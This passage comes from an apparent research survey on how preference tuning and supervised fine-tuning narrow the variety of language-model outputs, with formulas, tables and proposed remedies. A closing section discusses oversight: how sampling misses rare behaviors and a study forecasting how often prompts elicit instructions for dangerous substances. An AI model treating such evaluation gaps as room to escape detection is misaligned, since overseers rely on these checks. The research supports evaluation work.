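| Preference-tuned models compared with | Programs, ignoring quality | Programs, effective diversity | Stories, ignoring quality | Stories, effective diversity |
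|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | −2.29 | 1.29 | −4.58 | 1.53 |
| SFT models | −1.86 | 0.77 | −2.39 | 1.54 |

In every comparison, preference-tuned models score lower than SFT models on variety alone but higher when the measure also counts quality. They score higher because many more of their programs are valid. Among valid programs alone, theirs are less varied than those of SFT models (d = −1.31).

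The result for stories depends heavily on the judge. GPT-4.1 mini is itself a tuned model and may give higher ratings to the style that tuning produces, and its quality ratings enter the formula twice, once for each story in a pair. If two base stories have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.1, their score is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.08. Two tuned stories with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6 score 0.26. But if another judge rated the base stories at 0.6, they would score 0.32 and the ranking would reverse. Human ratings of a sample of the stories would show how much the result depends on using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

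The test for programs doesn't depend on taste, but its main comparisons appear to use a pairwise version of the score that, as published, also counts a working program and a broken one as different. If half of a model's 32 programs crash and the other half all do the same thing, 256 of the 496 pairs count as different, for a score of 0.52. A model that writes the same working program 32 times scores 0. The simple count gives both models 1/32, so it would be a safer basis for the comparison.

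The answer also depends on how many samples the user can draw and check. A model that rarely fails helps someone who reads every answer, but someone who can discard broken programs automatically could draw 128 samples from the base model in the example above and might get about 30 different programs that work. A score based on 32 samples can't show which model would produce more different working programs if the user drew many more.

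Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, also combine variety with quality, but they compare models with people. Each model gives ten answers to a prompt that allows many good ones, and a trained classifier groups the answers that a user would consider equivalent. One score is the number of groups. The other adds up quality ratings for only the first answer in each group. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) explains that later answers count for less because users lose patience. All 20 leading models tested were tuned, and they were significantly less varied than human writers. So a tuned model can offer more good variety than its base version and still offer less than a group of people.

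Larger models in *NoveltyBench* were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family, whereas Shypula and colleagues generally found the opposite. Adjusting for quality may explain the difference, since larger models produce more good answers. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), *NoveltyBench* takes its quality ratings from a reward model, so its quality score could also favor the tuned style, a problem the count of groups doesn't have.

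### How much variety each task needs

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue that no single measure suits every prompt, because a difference that is useful in one task can be an error in another. They distinguish eight kinds of task.

| Task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Which project won the 2014 ACM Software System Award? | Nothing except wording |
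| Several correct answers | Name a Harry Potter book | The answer |
| Random choice | Pick a number between 1 and 100 | The number |
| Problem with one solution | If 2⁸ = 4ˣ, what is x? | The method |
| Practical problem | Tighten a doorknob without a screwdriver | The solution or method |
| Facts about the world | Has any major country brought back the death penalty? | The perspective, within the facts |
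| Creative writing | Write a four-line love poem | Tone, theme, form and so on |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest one name for my son | The suggestion or view |

In the arithmetic example, one answer rewrites 4ˣ as 2²ˣ to get 8 = 2x, and another takes logarithms of both sides. Both give x = 4, and a third answer of x = 5 would add only an error. For the love poem, one answer compares love to spring and another has the ocean humming the loved one's name, and neither is more correct. The answers to the award question name two winners, at most one of which can be right.

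Combining several views in one answer does not work for every request. In the request for a boy's name, the user says that choices cause anxiety and asks for a single name, so a list would be a worse answer. Variety can then come only from giving different names in different answers. If a model always gave the same name, that name would suit each parent, but many children would have it.

To test their categories, Jain and colleagues had 11 people judge whether the answers in 105 pairs were meaningfully different, without showing them the categories. Language models given the categories agreed closely with the majority, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The correlation was 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for differences in vocabulary and 0.60 for the *NoveltyBench* classifier. Embedding distance did worst on questions with one correct answer (0.43), probably because it is also affected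 by wording. Each kind of task had only 15 pairs, and the researchers had to leave out the mathematics problems because several judges couldn't follow them.

Jain and colleagues also compared two ways of judging quality. When they told GPT-4o to answer a request for advice five times, each time from a different viewpoint, the average score from a general reward model fell from 0.98 to −0.91. When models graded the same answers against a checklist for each prompt, the score fell only from 4.78 to 4.12 out of 5. A researcher who used the reward model to filter out bad answers could remove much of the variety under study.

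For some tasks, the paper understates the remaining trade-off between diversity and quality by calling it negligible. For practical problems, the checklist score fell from 4.66 to 3.66. Part of that fall may be due to length, because GPT-4o had to fit all five answers into one reply of at most 1,024 tokens.

In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues applied more preference tuning to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. After DPO, the average number of meaningfully different answers out of five rose from about 2.5 to 3.3 for creative writing and from 1.8 to 2.2 for advice, so preference tuning doesn't always reduce this kind of variety. But Meta had already tuned the starting model, which may have removed most of the variety there was to lose.

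### Comparing models with people

A base model shows what tuning changed, but nobody chose its variety as a goal. For many tasks, it makes more sense to compare the tuned model with people who answer the same prompt. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, do this with the collision ratio:

R = (chance that two model answers match) / (chance that two human answers match)

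If p is the share of each answer, the chance of a match is Σ p², which is 1 minus the Simpson index. The model's answers are less varied than people's when R is above 1 and more varied when it is below 1. The table gives an example using an invented survey question with four possible answers.

| Source | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Chance of a match | Effective answers (Simpson) | R |
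|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 | |
| Model 1 | 75% | 18% | 7% | 0% | 0.60 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Model 2 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.30 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Model 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.83 |

The chance that two people's answers match is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Two of Model 1's answers match twice as often, so R = 2 and its effective number of answers is half as large. Model 2 reverses the popularity of the answers but still has a perfect R, because R measures only narrowing, not displacement.

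Skobelev and colleagues calculated R for four small tuned models on three large surveys of social and political opinion, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES) from the United States, and the World Values Survey (WVS). They prompted each model to answer as a person of a given age, sex, education and other traits, and compared its answers with those of real respondents from the same group. In a separate experiment, they compared the models' Python programs with human solutions to the same contest problems. Two programs almost never match exactly, so they replaced the chance of a match with the average structural similarity between two programs. The table shows the median R before any further training.

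| Model | GSS | ANES | WVS | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.42 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.92 | 1.64 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.74 |

The same model can be less varied than people in one task and more varied in another. The low values for the Qwen models' programs are less certain, because only 43% of the smaller model's outputs and 14% of the larger model's were valid Python, and the comparison leaves out the rest.

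Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median R was within 10% of 1 on every survey, and with all the data it was between 0.99 and 1.02. For programs, the final values were between 0.92 and 1.00. Training on a small amount of data sometimes moved R further from 1. For example, Qwen 3.5 2B started at 0.99 on the GSS and rose as high as 2.22 before returning to 1.

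A mathematical bound explains why enough data should work. The model's chance of a match differs from people's by at most the square root of the KL divergence, which here measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. Supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence. If it falls to 0.04, the difference is at most 0.2, so with a human value of 0.30 the model's can't exceed 0.50 and R can't exceed 1.67. The bound is of little use for long texts, because the divergence adds up over all the tokens, and once it reaches 1 the bound allows any difference.

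These results suggest that SFT doesn't have to narrow a model when the examples come from thousands of people. But all four models that the paper calls "base" were already tuned when the experiment began, so the experiment can't show how a true base model compares with people.

The survey results also confirm that R isn't enough by itself. Before the new training, Qwen 3.5 2B had an R near 1, but it and every other model would still have had to move at least 32% of their probability to other answers to match people on a typical question. After the training, the figure was 6% to 11%. Researchers should report this distance, called total variation, along with R.

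People aren't always the right standard either. Human answers to a question about the tides would include misconceptions, and a model with the same spread of answers would be wrong as often as people are. Where human variety is worth matching, R depends on which people the researcher chooses. A model with an R of 1 against respondents in one country could score well above or below 1 against those in another.

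### Choosing the reference and the measure

Researchers should choose a reference for comparison based on the claim they are making. To show what tuning changed, they need to compare the tuned model with its base model and should apply the same quality check to both. To show that a model's output is too uniform, they need to compare it with either the set of correct answers or a named group of people's answers to the same prompts. In both cases, the measure should count differences that matter to the user, among answers that pass a quality check that doesn't favor one style. For claims that output is too uniform, the table applies this rule to the eight types of prompt from the section on fair comparisons.

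| Type of prompt | Reference | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | The correct answer | Accuracy first, then variety of explanations among correct answers |
| Code | Human solutions that pass the tests | Different methods among programs that pass |
| Summary | Several human summaries of the same article | Choice and order of facts among accurate summaries |
| Continuation | Several human continuations of the same opening | Spread of grammatical features, and different events |
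| Story | Stories by many people from the same prompt | Effective number of plots, settings and names among coherent stories |
| Opinion | Survey answers from a named population | R and total variation if each answer takes one side; coverage, order and emphasis if it combines views |
| Advice | Suggestions from many people, checked by experts | Different sound suggestions in equal amounts of text |
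| Dialogue | Real replies in similar conversations | Spread of register, and different kinds of reply |

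## Testing explanations of the loss and ways to reverse it

Researchers have blamed the loss of variety on the objective that preference tuning maximizes, on the tastes of the people who compare answers, and on the narrow range of example answers that models imitate. Each explanation suggests a remedy, and trying it is one way to test the explanation. But a remedy that works doesn't prove the explanation, because it might work whatever the cause. For example, asking for five different jokes will probably produce more variety than asking for one, regardless of why the model repeated itself.

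### How a slight preference can take over

RLHF looks for the probabilities p(y) of the possible answers y that maximize

average of r(y) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here r(y) is the reward, p₀(y) is the answer's probability before preference tuning, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. KL(p ‖ p₀) is the average of ln(p(y) / p₀(y)) over the model's own answers. The solution to this problem served earlier to estimate how strongly tuning could promote favored words. To derive it, define

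p*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(p*(y) / p₀(y)) + β ln Z, and putting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model therefore gives every answer the probability p*(y).

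Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that are equally likely before tuning, and 55% of people prefer answer A. In the usual model of pairwise choices, this corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.2/β).

| β | Odds of A against B | Share of A | Effective answers (Shannon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 1.4 |
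| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 500 million to 1 | Almost 100% | 1.0 |

When β is 1, the model gives each answer as often as people prefer it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.05, nearly half the population almost never sees its preferred answer. The paper calculates that when 80% of people prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the optimal model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

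In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences. They show that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better reward models wouldn't prevent it. Without a KL penalty, the model would produce only the response the majority prefers, even if that majority were just 51%. Stopping the training early can soften the effect, but the training objective would still be wrong.

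Xiao and colleagues also show that the starting model's biases carry over to the tuned model. The 55% at β = 1 matches people's preferences only because the two answers started out equally likely. If A had started at 10%, its share at β = 1 would be about 12%, even though most people prefer A.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) extends this analysis to verifiable rewards. If two correct solutions earn the same reward, the factor e^(r/β) is the same for both, so the objective preserves any existing imbalance between them instead of creating one. A solution that was 99 times as likely as another before training is still 99 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, which many researchers expected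 to protect variety, often leads to an equally concentrated optimum.

### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames maximizing the average reward, and argues that the penalty only opposes the resulting collapse. The formula supports this second view, because removing the penalty makes the optimum narrower. But Slocum and colleagues have a point about the penalty's design, because a single β controls both how much it rewards variety and how much it punishes departures from the starting model.

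*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a KL penalty as a guarantee against mode collapse, because every answer that was possible before tuning keeps a probability above zero. The disagreement is mostly about what "collapse" means. With an 80% majority and β = 0.1, the minority answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, which satisfies the guarantee, but someone who reads a hundred answers will almost certainly not see it.

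Sharpening a preference isn't always harmful. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons of chat answers, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement may be random error. If 80% of raters choose the correct answer and the others misread the question, a model that always gives the correct answer is better than one that gives it 80% of the time. But when people disagree about whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to a menu, an example from Xiao and colleagues, the minority isn't mistaken. Preference data alone don't show whether a disagreement comes from error or from a difference in taste.

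The formula also describes a fully optimized model, which real training may not produce. Under the formula, a larger β should keep a model closer to a varied starting point, yet Kirk and colleagues found less within-prompt diversity with a stronger penalty. The formula also does not cover SFT, which uses no reward but removed most of the variety from Olmo 3's stories. The objective is therefore a plausible explanation for losses during preference tuning, but not for the whole loss.

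### Changing the objective

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the measure behind the Shannon index. The optimal probabilities are then proportional to e^r, which matches people's preferences under the pairwise model, and don't depend on the starting probabilities. The bonus can reward nonsense as well as useful variety, so in practice they apply it only to text that resembles natural language. The divergence between the tuned model's probabilities and those implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT 1.3B. This is good evidence that the method does what the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that the answers contained more ideas.

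Slocum and colleagues keep both parts of the penalty but give each its own strength. In their method, Soft Preference Learning, α controls the bonus for entropy and β controls how strongly the starting model matters. The optimum is

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(β/α) × e^(r(y)/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. With β at 0.05 and α at 0.1, the 55% majority in the example accounts for 88% of the output instead of 98%. In Soft Preference Learning, the ratio α/β works like a temperature for whole answers, flattening the choice among them while keeping the most likely answers most likely. Ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, which can make a text incoherent even partway through a word.

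The difference shows in two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. A DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, its names varied more, but some stories broke down into non-words and fragments of computer code. With Soft Preference Learning at a ratio of 2, the names and relationships varied, with far fewer such errors.

For a larger test, Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on HH-RLHF and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three diversity scores with each of three quality scores, which gave nine trade-offs. Soft Preference Learning did better than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine, and in six it did better than every sampling method they tried.

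They also tested how often 128 attempts at a mathematics problem included at least one correct answer. On the hardest school problems, their method beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. Trying varied approaches is most useful when the most likely one fails, and wastes attempts when that one works.

In theory, α = 1 would represent everyone's preferences in proportion, but the method worked best well below that value because quality fell as α rose. The experiments support the idea that the objective causes some of the narrowing, but they don't show that developers can match people's preferences without losing quality.

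GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead of the penalty. Two answers end up equally likely at the optimum when

r(y₁) + β ln p₀(y₁) = r(y₂) + β ln p₀(y₂)

GX-Chen and colleagues' method chooses a good answer with a high starting probability as an anchor, then raises the reward of other good answers, but not bad ones, until training would make them as likely as the anchor. Suppose two answers are equally good but start at 90% and 10%. With β at 0.05, the rarer one needs a bonus of 0.05 × ln 9 ≈ 0.11, which multiplies its odds relative to the other by nine and makes the two equally likely. They report that the method increases diversity without reducing quality, both in language models, on tasks with and without verifiable rewards, and in a model that designs molecules.

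Someone still has to decide which answers are good enough for the bonus, which is easy for mathematics problems and hard for stories. The bonus also depends on the probability of the exact text, and a story can be improbable because of an unusual plot, odd wording or length.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related remedy that divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This gives a larger reward to good outcomes that the model rarely produces, and makes the final probabilities proportional to the original rewards. Two equally good outcomes would therefore end up equally likely, even without a KL penalty.

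### A preference for familiar text

Changing the objective can't help if people's judgments are biased toward conventional answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that they are. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and to judge it more truthful. If raters do the same, they will favor the more typical of two equally good answers, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias.

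They use a base model's probability as a measure of how typical a text is. Leaving out a noise term, their formula for the reward is

r(y) = u(y) + w × ln p₀(y)

where u(y) is the answer's real usefulness and w is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × e^(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + w/β

Among equally useful answers, only the power γ changes their relative probabilities, and any positive w makes γ greater than 1. If w equals β, then γ is 2 and tuning squares the starting probabilities. Suppose three equally good story settings start at 60%, 30% and 10%. Their squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each by this total gives 78%, 20% and 2%, so the rarest setting nearly disappears even if no rater dislikes it. The effective number of settings falls from 2.5 to 1.8.

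To measure w, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and tested whether people rated the more typical answer as more helpful. They estimated w at 0.57 ± 0.07 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the base version of GLM 4.5. The association is clear, but its meaning is less certain for two reasons.

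Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear answer is more helpful than a muddled one, and a base model will often assign it a higher probability too. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

The other is the size of the effect. With w at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ would be 6.7, and the most common of the three settings would rise from 60% to 99%. But Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token, whereas the formula for the optimum uses the probability of the whole answer. If "per token" means an average over tokens, the weight for a 100-token answer is about 0.0057. Then γ is about 1.06, and the most common setting rises from 60% to 61%. So the data are evidence of a preference for typical text but don't show that it is strong enough to explain the observed loss.

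The theory also predicts that a tuned model will favor what its base model already favored. But "Elias" and "lighthouse" were rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data, and the base version of Llama 3.2 3B hardly ever used "nuanced". Typicality could still explain the lighthouse keepers if base models favor them specifically after a request for a story. Sampling such stories from Olmo's base model would show whether it does. It's hard to see how typicality could explain "nuanced", because the base and tuned models were continuing the same abstracts.

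If typicality bias matters, collecting more judgments of the same kind won't remove it. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, a perfectly estimated reward would still contain the raters' preference for conventional answers.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. The user prompts the model to sample several answers, usually five, from the full range of possibilities and to give a probability for each. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to produce the most typical joke, but asking for a set of jokes with probabilities should produce a typical set, which contains more than one kind of joke. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below a threshold, such as 10%, and lowering the threshold increases variety.

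In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. In one comparison it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept answering California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave a set of states with probabilities, the probabilities, averaged over ten attempts, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

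These results show that tuned models can still produce much of the missing variety, but not that typicality bias caused the loss. The prompt would work equally well if the objective or the example answers had made the model favor one joke.

The stated probabilities may also add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that simply asks for all possible answers. Its score, diversity coverage, is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. The table shows the scores after 50 answers. For open-ended questions, the highest possible total is that of 200 excellent answers, so 50 answers can score at most 25%. The other questions have a fixed set of correct answers, such as the days of the week.

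| Model and place of the request | Open-ended, list only | Open-ended, with probabilities | Fixed answers, list only | Fixed answers, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's message | 10.0% | 9.2% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 8.9% | 9.1% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 11.0% | 8.7% | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 7.3% | 7.3% | 68.1% | 68.6% |

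Asking for probabilities helped in some rows and hurt in others. For open-ended questions, each model did best when the user's message asked for a plain list. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling did better than plain lists, but they usually asked for five answers at a time and measured diversity with embeddings. Liu and colleagues asked for as many answers as possible and counted only distinct ones, weighted by quality. The most likely explanation for both results is that having its earlier answers in context helps a model avoid repeating them, and that the probabilities matter much less.

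Asking a model for a long list produces more distinct answers, but their average quality is lower. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of a set of real user requests, choosing one of 18 models at random for each request. Asking for one answer at a time gave an average of 13.7 distinct answers, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for all possible answers gave 27.8 distinct answers, with an average quality of 3.7. In a related test, the listed answers were about a third as long, and those later in the list were worse. A list is therefore a good way to find a title or a theme, but probably a poor way to write ten complete stories. A user could ask for a list of ideas first and then request each story separately.

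Using several models is another option, since no single model gave the best set of answers to every request. The best model overall reached a coverage of 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each request would have raised this to 33.0%, but that requires knowing the results in advance. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to predict the best model for each request, which reached 26.3%. Mixing answers from more than two models didn't help further.

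### Narrow example answers

SFT teaches a model to imitate its examples, so a narrow set of examples should make its outputs less varied. Earlier sections described some evidence for this. Training a smaller model on a larger model's summaries made the smaller model's summaries much more alike, while training other models on answers from thousands of people brought them close to human variety.

Springer and colleagues tested the explanation directly with SimpleStories, a collection of synthetic stories labeled by topic and persona. Each of their training sets had about 200,000 stories, with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. Models trained with ordinary SFT on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. Limiting the personas had the same kind of effect. Because the training sets were the same size, this is good evidence that less varied training examples make a model's output less varied.

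In other experiments, models that fitted the tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further. Larger models can fit the examples more closely, which may explain why Springer and colleagues found that larger tuned models were less varied than smaller ones.

Their remedy separates the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it, in three steps:

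- During pretraining, a language model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, setting and characters. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage.
- During SFT, each example answer has tags too. The model learns to write the answer that fits the tags, but the training ignores its predictions of the tags themselves, so the examples don't directly teach it which subjects to choose.
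- When a user sends a request, the model generates tags first and then an answer that fits them. The user sees only the answer.

Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch. The table shows story entropy, the same measure they used to compare the Qwen and Llama models.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
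| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

For the largest model, the share is (8.30 − 6.88) / (8.56 − 6.88) = 85%, the figure Springer and colleagues emphasize. The average over the three sizes is about 71%. The models trained with tags did about as well as the others on standard tests. The largest tagged model scored 36.4% on school mathematics, compared with 35.4% after ordinary SFT.

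The tags had to be part of pretraining. When Springer and colleagues applied the same SFT to a 1-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained without tags, it scored 7.06, slightly above the 6.64 for ordinary SFT. So developers can't easily add this method to an existing base model. The models were also small, and none were preference-tuned afterwards. Preference tuning could narrow the choice of tags again.

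The experiments are strong evidence that the choice of examples is a cause of the loss, and the remedy works as this explanation predicts. A simpler remedy would be to collect example answers from more people and models. This wouldn't require new pretraining, but it might lower their average quality.

### Is the variety hidden or gone?

Tuning may leave a model able to write stories other than its usual ones but very unlikely to do so, or it may remove that ability entirely. Better prompts or sampling methods could recover the other stories only in the first case. Much of the evidence supports that case, at least for short answers.

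In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate requests at temperature 1. It switched to B when they swapped the percentages, so the instruction did affect its answers. It answered 42 in 78% of cases when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52% of cases when told not to pick 42.

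Jang and colleagues then asked the same model to write out the probabilities in a single reply. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when the model gave one answer at a time. The error is the total variation distance between the answers and the target. The instructions stated the target, so writing out the probabilities required little more than copying, which makes the contrast less surprising.

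A test with real surveys is more informative, because the model didn't see the results. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and asked GPT-4o to answer each one as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers had an error of 0.46 against the real responses. In a repeated test, the model gave the same answer in all 50 attempts for 57% of the combinations of person and question, although each description would fit many real people with different opinions. The error was only 0.22 when the model was asked to estimate the distribution of responses directly. So it had more information about the range of opinion than its individual answers showed.

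Changing the prompt brought out some of this variety. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the person's description. This lowered the error from 0.46 to 0.36, while changes to spacing and punctuation had little effect. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also came closer to those in real surveys, which suggests that the added variety wasn't just noise.

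All three base models that Jang and colleagues tested also failed on both of the more complicated targets. But tuning increased the errors in all three families, including Mistral 7B, whose tuned version had only SFT. In OLMo 2, the average error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on code didn't increase the error in Qwen 2.5, so extra training alone isn't the cause.

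In another experiment, they varied how much of the weight change from tuning they added to the base version of Qwen 2.5. The error rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%. A developer could in principle use this method to make a model between the base and tuned versions, though the experiment didn't measure how useful the intermediate models were.

Raising the temperature is a poor way to recover hidden variety. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens differed by 14. Restoring a 70/30 split between them would take a temperature of about 17, but the provider allowed a maximum of 2.

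Even a moderate temperature can bring in more bad tokens than good ones. Suppose that at some point in a story, one good token has a probability of 90%, nine other good tokens have 1% each, and 10,000 bad tokens share the remaining 1%. At temperature 2, the program takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The most likely token falls to 8%, the nine other good tokens fall from a total of 9% to 8%, and the bad tokens rise to a total of 84%.

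*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a failure of shape calibration, in which the model puts too much probability on a few good tokens and leaves a long tail that mixes good and bad ones. The paper distinguishes this from a failure of order calibration, in which some bad tokens are more likely than some good ones. Methods such as top-p discard every token below a cutoff, so when the order is wrong, any cutoff must lose good tokens or admit bad ones. The losses multiply over a text. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten points, only 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, of the good texts remain possible.

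To find out whether the good tokens in the tail lead to different texts, Banayeeanzade and colleagues had one model complete a text from each candidate token and another judge whether the result was valid. They then sampled the first two tokens of an answer only from the valid candidates and let the model continue normally. The average embedding distance was 0.40, compared with 0.25 without any filter and 0.33 with the best ordinary cutoff. The scores varied a lot between prompts, but the filter applied to only two tokens per answer, so the result suggests that the model can still produce considerable variety. The method is far too slow for everyday use because it has to complete and judge a text for every candidate.

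The kind of failure depends on the task. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked to name a random US state, the valid tokens ranked highest, and a cutoff in exactly the right place made both validity and diversity nearly perfect. For random numbers, even a correctly placed cutoff didn't immediately give high diversity. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found these problems across 14 models, with larger models doing only slightly better, but they leave open which stage of training causes them.

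The evidence that tuning merely hides variety is weaker for long texts. Asking for several stories at once didn't restore the base model's variety, and switching off Olmo 3's reasoning restored little of it for stories or contested topics. A useful test would be to calculate how probable good, unusual stories from a base model are under the tuned model. Better sampling or a more specific request could still recover a story whose probability had fallen by a factor of a thousand, but a story that the tuned model could write only by copying it from the prompt would be lost for practical purposes.

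Jang and colleagues suggest that a lasting solution would have to reward sets of answers. If training rewards each answer separately, a model maximizes its reward by always repeating the highest-scoring one. They haven't tested this solution, and developers would have to decide how much the answers to each kind of request should vary.

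## What uniform output means for overseeing AI systems

People who oversee a language model learn about it mainly by sampling its answers, and they increasingly have other models check those answers. Both methods depend on variety, because the sample has to include the behavior in question and the checker must not make the same mistakes as the model it checks. A uniform style can also distort ratings, though it makes a model easier to recognize. Researchers have measured most of these effects, but few have compared base and tuned models, so they often have to infer the role of tuning.

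### How many samples reveal a rare behavior

If a behavior occurs in a share p of a model's answers, the chance that n independent samples include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of answers | Chance in 100 samples | Chance in 1,000 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |

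Suppose tuning lowers a behavior's rate from 5% to 0.1%. The model has improved, but a test with 100 samples now misses the behavior nine times out of ten. Over a million similar requests, the behavior would still occur about a thousand times.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of samples. Suppose the behavior occurs in 0.1% of answers overall because one prompt in a thousand always triggers it. A hundred answers to a single randomly chosen prompt then have a 0.1% chance of revealing it, while one answer to each of a hundred prompts has a 9.5% chance. Uniform answers to one prompt are weak evidence of how the model answers others. In Jang and colleagues' test, for example, swapping two percentages in the prompt flipped GPT-4o's answer.

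In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk that untested prompts will produce a rare behavior. They measure each test prompt's probability of producing the behavior and track how the highest probability, p, grows with the number of prompts. In their method, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%, the forecast is 4.6% for 10,000 prompts and 13% for 100,000.

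Tests of this forecasting method used prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, on two Claude models and their base versions. Each forecast used at most 1,000 prompts to estimate how likely the worst of up to 90,000 prompts was to produce harmful output, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling but misses harmful answers worded differently. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and attackers can change theirs. The 72% figure combines base and tuned models, so it doesn't show whether tuning concentrates risk in fewer prompts.

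### Repeated answers as a check for errors

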